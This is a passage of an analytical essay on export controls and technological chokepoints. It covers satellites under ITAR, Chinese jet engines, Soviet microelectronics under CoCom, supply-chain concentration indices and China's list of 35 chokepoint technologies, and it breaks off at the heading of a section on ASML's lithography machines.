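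How much business the rules cost American companies is disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported an early study that mainly blamed the controls, and an article in Breaking Defense gives a later and much higher estimate of the damage. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, argues that people have exaggerated their effect. The three accounts also disagree about how far the American share fell:

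| Account | Before the fall | Low point reported | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | 75% (average over about a decade) | 45% (2000) | not given |
| Breaking Defense | about 70% | under 30% (2008) | not given |
| Hoffner | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | 69% (2013) |

Hoffner's strongest evidence is that the American share recovered. In 2011 a trade expert said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* that the lost share was gone permanently. Two years later the share was higher than it had been before the rules changed, although satellites were still under ITAR. Hoffner acknowledges that it might have been higher still without the rules. The figures may also count different things. If they include satellites that the American government bought from American companies, they partly reflect sales that no foreign competitor could have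 won.

The timing of the fall is another reason to doubt that the rules caused most of it. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. A collapse in 2000 therefore came too early to result mainly from a change in March 1999, at least if the early study used figures of this kind. The market was also shrinking. World revenue from making satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Via Satellite (2000), and the dot-com crash soon weakened the market further.

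Lost sales give a rough estimate of how much of the decline the rules caused. In a 2007 government survey that Hoffner summarises, American space companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006, or about $600 million a year. A fall from 63% to 41% of a $10 billion market would cost $2.2 billion a year, so on these figures licensing explains roughly a quarter of the decline. The true share could be lower, because the survey also covered space products other than satellites, or higher, because it would have missed foreign customers who never asked an American company for a price.

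Some other estimates are larger. Breaking Defense cites an industry association's figure of $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year. The Space Review puts the total from 1999 to the mid-2000s at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. It also reports that Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. Alcatel clearly benefited, but it could not have won much of that share with ITAR-free satellites, since the first one had not yet been launched. The rules probably did real damage to American sales without causing most of the decline.

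The presence of independent European manufacturers was the best warning that the United States could not keep satellites from China by itself. European companies already had the capital and long experience needed to build good satellites, so those requirements did not protect American control. The Europeans also had a useful complement in cheap Chinese rockets, which could launch their satellites.

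System integration also protected the American position, because a satellite contains many parts and under the rules even a minor American one could keep it off a Chinese rocket. The State Department eventually found that the most profitable "ITAR-free" model, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained controlled American parts, for which several American suppliers had failed to get licences. By 2013 its manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped its ITAR-free line. European companies had found it easier to take sales from American satellite makers than to do without American components. When Congress moved satellites back to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, it kept the ban on sending them or their American parts to China.

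## Historical cases in which the leverage lasted

Britain banned skilled workers like Samuel Slater from emigrating, yet an American mill was spinning cotton on his machines about a year after he arrived. In 1975 Britain sold China the right to make a jet engine, along with machinery and training, and Chinese factories took about thirty years to produce it in quantity. China can now build engines for its own fighters, but its airliner still uses Western engines.

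### The jet engine that Britain sold to China

The hot gas that spins a jet engine's turbine can be hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because of how the foundry casts them and because air flowing through tiny holes cools them. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that impurities in the casting or slight variations in the width of the holes can be catastrophic. An engineer can't learn how to cast thousands of these blades by measuring a finished one.

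Britain sold China the Rolls-Royce Spey, the engine that powered British Phantom fighters. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) describes what went wrong. The Xian Aero-Engine Company bought lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. But it agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from Rolls-Royce kits, because it believed it could learn the rest by taking a few samples apart. It kept Rolls-Royce's advisers out of the factory and sent staff to question them at their hotels. This baffled the advisers, who thought the way to master an engine was to produce it in series. Making parts for only four engines gave the company just two doublings of experience on a Wright's law curve.

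Xian struggled for another two decades. In 1996 it set up a joint venture with Rolls-Royce to make turbine blades and other parts for civil aircraft, and China certified its own version of the Spey, the WS-9, in about 2003. Cheung and colleagues date series production to the late 2000s. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, says the line did not produce home-grown engines until 2013, although this was originally expected to take about ten years. The design was about forty years old by either date.

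Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. China's leaders gave priority to nuclear weapons and missiles, and the Cultural Revolution disrupted the industry. Over 20 years China spent 150 million yuan developing the WP-6, its main fighter engine of the period, which was about 5% of the cost of a comparable Western programme. The Soviet Union's break with China in 1960 also cut short the training of a generation of Chinese engineers. As late as 2010, the Chinese Academy of Engineering had only five aero-engine specialists, most of them retired. The Spey case is therefore good evidence that a licence and machines are not enough, but it is a poor guide to how long a well-funded rival would take.

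### Fighter engines and the Russian alternative

The money came later. Gilli and Gilli report that China spent some $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015.

Western governments couldn't have grounded China's fighters while it was learning to build its own jet engines, because it could buy engines from Russia. They embargoed arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, but Russia's engine makers badly needed customers after the Soviet collapse. Chinese purchases of one Russian engine, the AL-31F, rose from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011.

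Russia then had leverage of its own. An unnamed insider quoted by the defence news site Warrior Maven said that Russia wanted China to buy more Su-35 fighters in exchange for engine deals, although the insider considered the Su-35's radar and electronics inferior to those of Chinese aircraft. If so, Russia was demanding something extra in return for its engines, much as the hegemon does in Clayton and colleagues' model.

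China used Russian technology to develop the WS-10 engine. At one point, the Chinese engines in its copy of Russia's Su-27 fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the engines in the original.

The more powerful WS-15, intended for China's J-20 stealth fighter, had similar trouble. Work began in the late 1990s. One engine exploded during a ground test in 2015, and in 2018 an anonymous source said that engineers still hadn't found the main cause of the engine's problems. According to Holderness and colleagues, the WS-15 first flew on a J-20 in 2022, but Chinese engines still lasted at most a quarter as long as Western ones.

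Engines that wear out quickly are expensive, but their short life does little to preserve a foreign supplier's leverage, because an air force can buy four engines for every one its rivals buy, and a government can order it to do so. Once China can power its fighters with tolerable engines of its own, Russia can no longer ground them by withholding Russian ones.

Some of China's dependence has shifted to the machines that make the engines, as may also have happened with pen tips. Chinese engine factories still import their most complex machine tools, which cut metal along five or seven axes, from Germany, Japan, Italy and probably South Korea.

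### The C919 airliner

Airlines are harder to satisfy than air forces, since engines that burn too much fuel or spend too long in maintenance can wipe out an airline's profits. The C919, China's first large airliner built to international standards, entered service in 2023 with LEAP-1C engines from CFM, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. During the 2025 trade dispute, the United States suspended licences to export these engines and related technology to China, but later restored them.

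China's replacement, the CJ-1000A, had completed most of its certification tests by late 2026, and people in the industry expected approval in 2027 or 2028, according to 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha. Regulators will then have to re-examine the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wings, and how well the engine works with the flight controls, because a new engine counts as a major change to an airliner's design. They will also check the quality of series production. Only after that can airlines find out whether the engine meets its target of burning 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C. Passengers are unlikely to fly with it much before 2030.

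Even then, the CJ-1000A will protect only part of the Chinese fleet. Comoglio (2026), in *GE Aerospace Signs Record CIIE Deals Including 202 LEAP-1A Engines*, reports that GE signed deals worth more than $12.9 billion in China in November 2026, including 202 engines for China Eastern. Those engines fit the Airbus A320neo. The CJ-1000A can't replace them because China is developing and certifying it for a different aircraft.

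Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at China Southern's base in Zhuhai, says the purpose of a Chinese engine is to secure the supply and give airlines more choice, and that China doesn't mean to replace every imported engine. Once approved, the engine would let China keep building C919s during a cut-off even if airlines preferred the LEAP, so it would weaken the American threat to cut off supply before it took many American sales.

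China's fighter and airliner engines are a useful comparison because most of the engineering is the same. Western leverage over fighter engines ended when Russia began selling them to China, which can now meet much of its military need with engines that no airline would accept. Only the United States and its allies sell a suitable engine for the C919 airliner, and a replacement has to satisfy regulators and airlines as well as the Chinese state.

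### Why samples did not save Soviet microelectronics

The Soviet Union faced a broader set of controls. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to withhold technologies with military uses, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery. Japan and most of NATO took part, and it lasted until 1994.

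Soviet policy was largely to copy Western designs. From the late 1960s Soviet engineers built computers modelled on IBM's System/360, and Soviet chipmakers later reproduced American chips such as Intel's 8080 microprocessor. Spies and smugglers kept the engineers and chipmakers well supplied. A 1985 CIA assessment, which Cheung and colleagues summarise, found that Western documents and hardware were helping more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. It estimated that this material could save up to two years on advanced projects and up to five on those at an earlier stage.

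Still, the gap remained. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on CoCom's lessons for today's controls, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's work on export controls. Mountain thought controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

One problem was that a copied chip was out of date by the time it reached production. Suppose Soviet engineers needed a year to get a new American chip and four more to make it. If the number of transistors on American chips doubled every two years, the Soviet copy would have had less than a fifth as many as the newest American chip when production began. Copying faster would have narrowed the gap, but copying alone could not have closed it.

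A sample chip also reveals the circuit but not how pure the chemicals were, how hot the furnace was or how many chips the maker threw away. Irwin and Klenow found that little experience carries over from one generation of memory chips to the next, so a country that copied each new chip had to learn to manufacture it almost from scratch. The Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon in 1976, defined technology as the know-how to design and manufacture a product, and American officials shifted their controls towards such know-how and away from finished goods.

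Soviet submarine propellers help show the difference between knowing how to make something and having the tools to make it. The Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. The Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg then sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery, in breach of CoCom's rules. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers.

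In that case, the rival lacked one tool, and two disloyal suppliers were enough to provide it. A chip factory needs many different tools and very pure materials, all working together, so a single illicit sale would have done much less to help a rival build one.

It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes it more to an economy that could not absorb foreign technology or spread it from one factory to the next. Such an economy might have fallen behind without any controls. The Soviet Union also remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite its second-rate electronics, and the CIA found that weak enforcement had helped it apply integrated circuits to weapons faster than expected. The West therefore kept its technical lead more successfully than any power to coerce the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that controls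 on China will be less effective, because Chinese companies do absorb and improve the technology they obtain.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli use two arms races to argue that copying has become much harder since the early 20th century. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain commissioned in 1906, made all existing battleships obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though the country had little more than a decade of experience building warships and the head of its navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines it needed.

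German industry already had most of the necessary skills. Krupp's 6-inch armour plate was about as effective as 8-inch plate from a British maker, and the chemical industry supplied powerful propellant for the guns. By 1911 even companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. By the article's figures, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

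China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more foreign information than Germany ever had. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. The fighter, the J-20, still did not enter service until 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the American F-22. They thought its sides, rear and small forward wings made it too visible to radar, and its engines were too weak. Chinese media also reported problems with its flight-control software.

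"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argues that weapons have become too complex to copy from documents. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three screws that stick out less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility. Samuel Slater could memorize the design of a spinning mill, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on America's F-35, and none of them could have taken knowledge of more than a small part of it to another country.

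Even the inventor can lose such knowledge. The United States made Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads, in the 1980s, but failed to reproduce it in the 1990s and again in 2005 because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. It succeeded after spending ten years and more than $90 million.

With only two main cases, it is hard to tell whether complexity or something else explains the different outcomes. Germany in 1906 was among the world's leaders in steel and chemistry, while China in the late 1990s was still fairly poor and building aircraft to old Soviet designs. Japan's experience with the F-2 fighter is some evidence that complexity mattered. Japan was rich, excelled in advanced technology and had decades of American help, but the F-2 was no better than the F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

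The comparison of cost and time is weaker. Gilli and Gilli say that a J-20 cost only 14 to 20% less than an F-22, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million and $143 million, imply a saving of 16 to 30%. They also note that China took as long to develop the J-20 as the United States did to develop the F-22. But China started much further back, so taking the same time means it advanced faster.

### The critics and how the prediction has held up

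Gilli and Gilli quote Horowitz as one of the scholars who thought copying military hardware was fairly easy. Horowitz had warned that as weapons drew more on commercial technology, armed forces might quickly reverse engineer one another's systems. Against this earlier view, the Gillis argue that civilian skills transfer to weapons much less than they used to. A carmaker could switch to aircraft engines during the First World War, but no commercial company today has, or needs, machine tools as precise as those for military engines. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in an exchange with the Gillis, *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019).

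Mauro Gilli told Gady that money and determination could not replace experience in building fighter engines. China had been working on them since the 1980s and had spent over $20 billion in a decade, he said, yet its best engines still exploded on the test stand. He was responding to other political scientists, who had argued that a state with enough political will can catch up.

The political scientist Robert Farley pointed out that China might trail the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little when aircraft have to hide from constantly improving radar. They also noted that stealth had spread slowly even though a Soviet physicist had published the basic theory in 1962. Their point about radar applies to a direct fight between the two countries' best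 aircraft, but it matters less to a country that wants a better fighter than its neighbour's.

In some cases, China also doesn't need to copy. Gady suggested that anti-ship missiles costing around $1 million or less might threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier. Mauro Gilli agreed that such weapons are often much cheaper than their targets, but noted that China was also building carriers, submarines and fighters, so it evidently didn't think missiles were enough.

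Seven years later, the prediction that China would not catch up soon looks right about quality, as far as anyone can tell, but too pessimistic about China's engines. The WS-15 flew only four years after the reports that engineers could find no fundamental solution to its problems. In *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, Gargagliano (2025) criticises comparisons that simply count J-20s alongside American F-22s and F-35s. Outsiders have little evidence of how well the J-20 avoids radar detection.

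Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a June 2026 analysis by the American Air Force. The analysis found that China credits American success with stealth mainly to advanced technology, when the key was to use stealth as one part of an integrated air campaign. If so, the American lead is protected partly by things like planning and training, which a stolen design doesn't include. The analysis may flatter the United States, though, because its own Air Force produced it.

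The United States has less leverage over other buyers. Wong argues in *China's Copycat Fighter* that China's newer J-35 is not as good as the F-35, but good enough and cheap enough to take export sales from it. A country that the United States refuses to supply could then buy from China instead, even if China never matches the best American fighter.

### Which factors separate the cases

Japan has also kept its leverage over specialised chemicals for chipmaking, and China has kept its leverage over rare-earth refining. The table compares the three cases above with the four in which the supplier lost its leverage. It includes aircraft engines only for airliners, because Western control over China's fighter engines did not last.

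| | Spinning machines | Nitrate | Enriched uranium | Satellites | Airliner engines | Soviet chips | Stealth fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost for some years | Lasting | Lead lasted | Lead lasting but narrower |
| Capital intensity | Low | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Learning-curve depth | High | High | High | High | High | High | High |
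| Independent suppliers | None | None | Yes | Yes | None | None, but leaks | None |
| System integration | Low | High | Medium | High | High | High | Very high |
| Complements protecting the leader | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Rival's resources | Small | Large | Large | Large | Large since about 2010 | Large but badly used | Large |
| Rival's access to know-how | Easy | Invented its own | Already had it | Already had it | Slow | Slow | Slow |
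| Leader's progress | Steady | Little | Slow | Steady | Steady | Fast | Steady |

Capital intensity doesn't distinguish the cases where the leverage lasted from those where it was lost. It was high in six of the seven cases, and the leverage was lost in the seventh. All seven technologies took a lot of experience to master, so that can't explain the different outcomes either. It mattered more whether the rival already had the experience, as European satellite makers did, or could hire someone who had it. The rival's resources don't explain the outcomes, since a poor country broke Britain's hold on spinning and a rich one still buys its airliner engines abroad.

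An independent supplier is a good sign that leverage will fail, and the Russian engines in China's fighters fit this pattern. But leverage can also fail without one, as it did for Britain and Chile, which faced no comparable competitor. System integration was high in every case where leverage lasted, but it was also high in nitrate and satellites, where leverage failed.

The need for complements clearly separates the cases where leverage lasted from those where it didn't. German nitrate did the same job as Chilean nitrate, and a reactor could run on anyone's enriched uranium. But an airliner engine needs an aircraft certified to use it, and a Soviet chip factory needed tools, materials and customers that the Soviet economy was bad at providing. Access to know-how separates the cases almost as well. The exception is nitrate, where Germany had to invent high-pressure chemistry and did so within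 a few years. The leader's own progress helped most in chips, but the other cases show no clear pattern.

With eight factors and only seven cases, a clean split can easily be luck. If each rating were one of two values chosen by coin toss, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one factor split the cases cleanly in the expected direction. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because these ratings are rough judgements made after the outcomes were known. In 1999, for instance, an observer might have rated the complements protecting American satellite makers as strong, since even their European competitors relied on American components.

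These cases are also well known, and they don't all measure the same thing. China was never a customer for the F-22, so the stealth case shows how slowly a rival copies, not how long a supplier can coerce a buyer. The Soviet case ended because the Soviet Union collapsed. Airliner engines could still become a case in which the leverage failed, perhaps around 2030, if the CJ-1000A proves reliable enough to keep the C919 in production without Western help.

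## Maps of chokepoints and what they can predict

Maps of today's chokepoints avoid hindsight because nobody knows yet which chokepoints will last. Analysts make these maps by dividing a supply chain into steps, finding out who can supply each one, and rating the steps by market share, expert judgement or what buyers say they can't get elsewhere.

The number of chokepoints analysts find depends on how finely they divide the supply chain. In *Research on Identifying "Bottleneck" Key Technologies Based on Patent Mining*, Yang, Wu and colleagues used machine learning to search patents and found 305 chokepoints in analytical instruments alone. China's best-known list has 35 for its whole economy. *Research Progress on Connotation Characteristics and Identification Methods of Strangle Technology*, a review of Chinese work on identifying chokepoints, calls the methods immature and their data sources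 too narrow.

### Market shares on a single scale

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured each step of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which regulators use to judge how concentrated a market is. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²) and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

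| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. The figure for AI models is only a rough guide because it comes from one day of traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Where a source reports small suppliers as one group, Akimitsu leaves that group out of the sum of squared shares, so those scores are minimums. Some of the highest scores are just the square of the leader's share (90²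 is 8,100), so they add no information beyond that share.

The scale also mixes units, because Akimitsu counts firms at most steps but countries for minerals. Counted by country, the developers of leading AI models would score above 5,000, since nearly all are American or Chinese, and memory would score about 6,600, since two of its three makers are South Korean. Governments impose export controls, so counting countries gives a better idea of leverage than counting firms, and counting alliances may be better still. If the United States and South Korea agreed to refuse a buyer, that buyer would have no memory supplier, even though the index shows three competing firms.

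### Minerals are most concentrated at the refinery

For minerals, Akimitsu applied the same index to reserves in the ground, mining and refining:

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's supply. Akimitsu concludes that countries built most of these chokepoints, and that industrial policy can therefore move them. The clearest example is gallium, which has no deposits of its own and occurs as a trace in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between bauxite and aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing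 could supply five times as much gallium as is now produced.

Some chokepoints, such as ASML's, were built by people and don't depend on geology, but that does not tell us how soon others can build an alternative. A new mine usually takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, and a new refinery can fail if the dominant supplier cuts its prices. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

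Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. If it made up 0.1%, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip only 0.9% more expensive. Akimitsu therefore thinks the danger is losing the supply altogether, rather than paying more for it. Gallium's small share of the cost should also make it easier to reduce dependence on China, because buyers could afford to pay a new producer several times the Chinese price. China began licensing gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Companies have since announced recovery projects in six countries, though China still produced 99% of the world's supply in 2025.

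### Scoring how hard a supply is to replace

*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) offers a different kind of map. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, published it for governments of middle-sized powers. A government scores a technology from 1 to 5 on 12 indicators. Four cover the government's exposure, four cover the technology's strategic importance, and four cover whether the government could feasibly do anything about the problem.

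The exposure indicators separate several factors that market share combines. Substitutability measures whether an equivalent product exists anywhere in the world. Time to replace measures how long a country would need to restore the same capability at full scale if it had enough money. Supplier concentration and switching costs have their own scores. Feasibility covers the difficulty of building the technology at home, including capital and tacit knowledge.

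Cloud computing shows why this separation is useful. It scores only 1,410 on Akimitsu's worldwide index, but Sim and colleagues judge Britain's dependence on foreign cloud companies to be high. Fewer than 1% of British customers switch provider each year, and a British-owned alternative, UKCloud, collapsed. Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80% of the British market, which would give that market an HHI of at least 2,450, but even that figure would not measure how rarely customers switch.

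The scoring is less useful for judging how long a chokepoint will last. A technology that a country could replace in one to three years scores 4, and anything that would take longer scores 5, so a five-year chokepoint and a fifty-year one can both score 5. Two of the indicators also overlap, because the definition of substitutability excludes time but its top score goes to technologies whose replacement needs years of research. Sim and colleagues designed the framework to set priorities and say it does not predict supply shocks. Analysts could still use it to make testable forecasts if they gave a range of dates instead of a score.

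### China's list of 35 technologies

*Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published the country's list of 35 chokepoints as a series of articles between April and July 2018. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024) calls this the most complete and concrete list of its kind. Eight items concern the design and manufacture of advanced chips, according to Defense One (2024). The others include bearings for tunnel-boring machines and safety standards for aircraft engines.

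Ben Murphy analysed the articles for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and found that Chinese companies often caused the dependence themselves by choosing foreign parts over untested domestic ones. An appendix to Murphy's work, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, summarises each article. One Chinese oil company refused to use domestic underwater connectors because a failure would cost it far too much. Makers of tunnel-boring machines imported the main bearing for a similar reason. The bearing is about 5% of the machine's cost, but it may be impossible to repair if it breaks underground.

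A researcher quoted in the article on chip-design software thought that Chinese engineers would pirate the foreign programs during a short ban and wait for it to end, and that only a ban lasting decades would force them to adopt domestic software.

The articles rely on Chinese engineers and managers, many of whom wanted state support and so had a reason to stress how far behind China was. Still, the list predates the results of China's efforts to catch up, so it is a better test than a set of famous cases.

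### How many has China mastered?

The most commonly given count is 21 or slightly more. *China's 35 Critical Technologies*, a blog post from about early 2023 by the hardware vendor DiskMFR, says China had overcome at least 21. Zhang (2025), in *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies*, translated a Chinese article that reports domestic substitution in "over 21 areas". Zhang's introduction says China has broken foreign monopolies in 60 to 70% of the 35, which would be 21 to 24, but the article reports only "meaningful breakthroughs or partial progress" in that share.

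The article names just 18 of the technologies:

| Claimed status in May 2025 | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Replaced or nearly so (10) | Heavy-duty gas turbines, landing-gear steel, lidar, vacuum evaporators, touch sensors, underwater connectors, battery separators, fuel-cell materials, microspheres, bearing steel |
| Partly replaced (4) | Lithography machines, chips, operating systems, chip-design software |
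| Still foreign (4) | Reagents for mapping RNA, transmission electron microscopes, airworthiness standards, ultra-precision polishing |

It gives no sources for these judgements. Because its total matches one from two years earlier, it may simply have repeated an old count.

Some of the evidence in DiskMFR's post is very thin. Its claim about lidar, the laser sensors that help cars see, rests on one company's product, and its claim about touch sensors rests on university research. For engine nacelles, the housings around jet engines, it reports only that a foreign one had arrived in Tianjin for assembly in China. The entry on landing-gear steel says the steelmaker Baosteel's product will be able to replace foreign steel in later C919 airliners. The 2018 article said much the same when it listed the steel as a chokepoint, although Zhang's translation says the C919 now uses Baosteel's product.

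The gas turbine in DiskMFR's post ran at full load in 2020, which is good evidence that the product works. But it produces 50 megawatts, the smallest output that the 2018 article counted as heavy-duty, so it is weak evidence that China can replace the larger turbines it imports.

The state broadcaster CCTV is the only source for the claim that a Chinese breakthrough cut Japanese suppliers' prices by 84% for the material that coats touchscreens with a conducting film. But the 2018 article said prices had already fallen 90% from their peak and foreign suppliers were driving small Chinese producers out of business. The breakthrough may therefore explain only part of the later fall.

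Even careful assessors would struggle to produce an exact count. *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* (Ding 2023) points out that people define indigenous innovation in different ways and that the line between Chinese and foreign companies has blurred. A joint venture making a foreign design in China could count as Chinese or foreign.

Chinese engineers who assessed a different list were more cautious. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Breakthrough Development Effectiveness in Ten Key Areas*, found that of 16 industries from the Made in China 2025 plan, seven had met or exceeded their goals, eight had largely met them but still trailed the world's best, and one had fallen well short. In information technology, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry*, still found weaknesses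 in core components, advanced chip processes and high-end software. Many of the unsolved problems in Zhang's translation are in the same areas, so the pattern of where problems remain is more believable than the total of 21.

### What separates the mastered technologies from the rest

The number of suppliers in 2018 is a poor guide to what China later claimed to have replaced:

| Technology | Main suppliers in 2018 | Claimed status in 2025 |
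|---|---|---|
| High-end vacuum evaporators | One | Replaced or nearly so |
| Microspheres for screens | One or two | Replaced or nearly so |
| Lidar for self-driving cars | One with over 80% | Replaced or nearly so |
| Heavy-duty gas turbines | Four | Replaced or nearly so |
| Chip-design software | Three with 70% | Partly replaced |
| Phone operating systems | Two | Partly replaced |
| Transmission electron microscopes | Three | Still foreign |

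Demand within China seems to explain more. Battery separators go into electric-car batteries, and China became the largest maker of these batteries in 2017. Chinese factories use evaporators and microspheres to make huge numbers of screens. A new supplier in these industries can find large customers nearby and learn from their complaints. Electron microscopes and reagents for mapping RNA go to laboratories, which buy far less and care about a product's reputation. When two leading journals asked a Chinese researcher for an RNA-mapping experiment, the researcher's laboratory had to import the materials.

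Complements also help explain which technologies remain foreign. Huawei's HarmonyOS, the main Chinese phone operating system, had 2% of the world market at the end of 2022 and a little over 4% by 2025. It works, but it has fewer apps and users than Android or Apple's system. China's safety rules for aircraft engines closely resemble the American ones, but foreign regulators give the Chinese rules little weight because few Chinese engines have been in service, and laboratory research can't supply that experience.

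Slow change in a technology can help a rival catch up, but so can fast change. Landing-gear steel was a fairly fixed target, since an American company developed the standard alloy in 1952. Lidar changed quickly, which may have helped China. Velodyne, the American leader, made spinning sensors, and a Chinese expert said in 2018 that newer sensors without moving parts would let Chinese firms start level with foreign ones. Han (2025), in *Case study and enlightenment of key and core technology research*, similarly looks for openings in a technology's stage of development, market demand and type of product.

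The result for system integration is less clear, because evaporators and gas turbines are both complicated machines. If the gas turbine belongs in the middle group, as its size suggests, the pattern is slightly stronger, with most of the replaced items being materials or single components. The articles contain too little information about the cost of entering each market to test capital intensity.

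All these comparisons depend on the same doubtful ratings. Industries with many customers have more companies announcing breakthroughs, so demand may partly explain claims of success as well as actual success.

### Concentration today and leverage tomorrow

Concentration is a reasonable guide to how much a cut-off would hurt now, if substitutes are poor. It is close to the share of supply that Clayton and colleagues' formula treats as withheld. But gallium and leading-edge lithography have almost the same HHI, even though gallium production looks much easier to replicate. Other countries could recover gallium by adding equipment to plants they already run. A rival to ASML would need extremely precise optics, high-power lasers and ultra-high vacuum, working together with almost no failures.

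There is a good argument that concentration predicts survival. If a market stays concentrated for years while buyers want an alternative, something is probably keeping newcomers out. Nikon and Canon, for example, both abandoned the race to make the most advanced lithography machines. Price wars and the leader's greater experience can keep newcomers out too. The concentration scores for gallium, graphite, tungsten and cobalt production were all above 4,800 in 2020 and still above 5,500 in 2025.

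Five years is a short test, though, and China did not begin to restrict gallium until 2023. Before then, buyers had little reason to pay for an alternative to a cheap and reliable supply. A market can stay concentrated for decades because nobody can enter it or because nobody has had a reason to, and the HHI is the same in both cases. Only a market that nobody can enter is likely to stay concentrated once the supplier starts threatening buyers.

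The index is more useful for judging whether a buyer could switch to another supplier, as long as the analyst counts only suppliers willing to sell to that buyer. It can't show whether the buyer could manage without the product. From 2020 to 2025, carmakers became less dependent on cobalt, as cobalt-free batteries went from about 10% of the electric-vehicle market to more than 55%. Over the same years, the HHI for cobalt mining rose from 4,865 to 5,562, which on its own suggests growing leverage for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the main producer.

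## Forecasts of when China will make its own lithography machines

Market shares don't show when a chokepoint will end, but forecasters have tried to estimate when China will replace ASML's lithography machines with its own. Chinese chipmakers need ASML's machines to make advanced chips and can buy them only with foreign governments' permission.

### What the machines do

A lithography machine uses light to print a mask's pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist. Chipmakers label each generation of chips with a number, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, and a smaller number means denser circuits.

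Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer lines. They can make 28 nm chips with single exposures. Chipmakers can also use them to make 7 nm chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and ruins more chips.

EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light with a much shorter wavelength than immersion machines do. Glass lenses absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and that the mirrors alone take months to make. The most advanced machines weigh 180 tons. An EUV machine costs around $250 million, compared with about $90 million for an immersion machine.

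### Why ASML is so hard to copy

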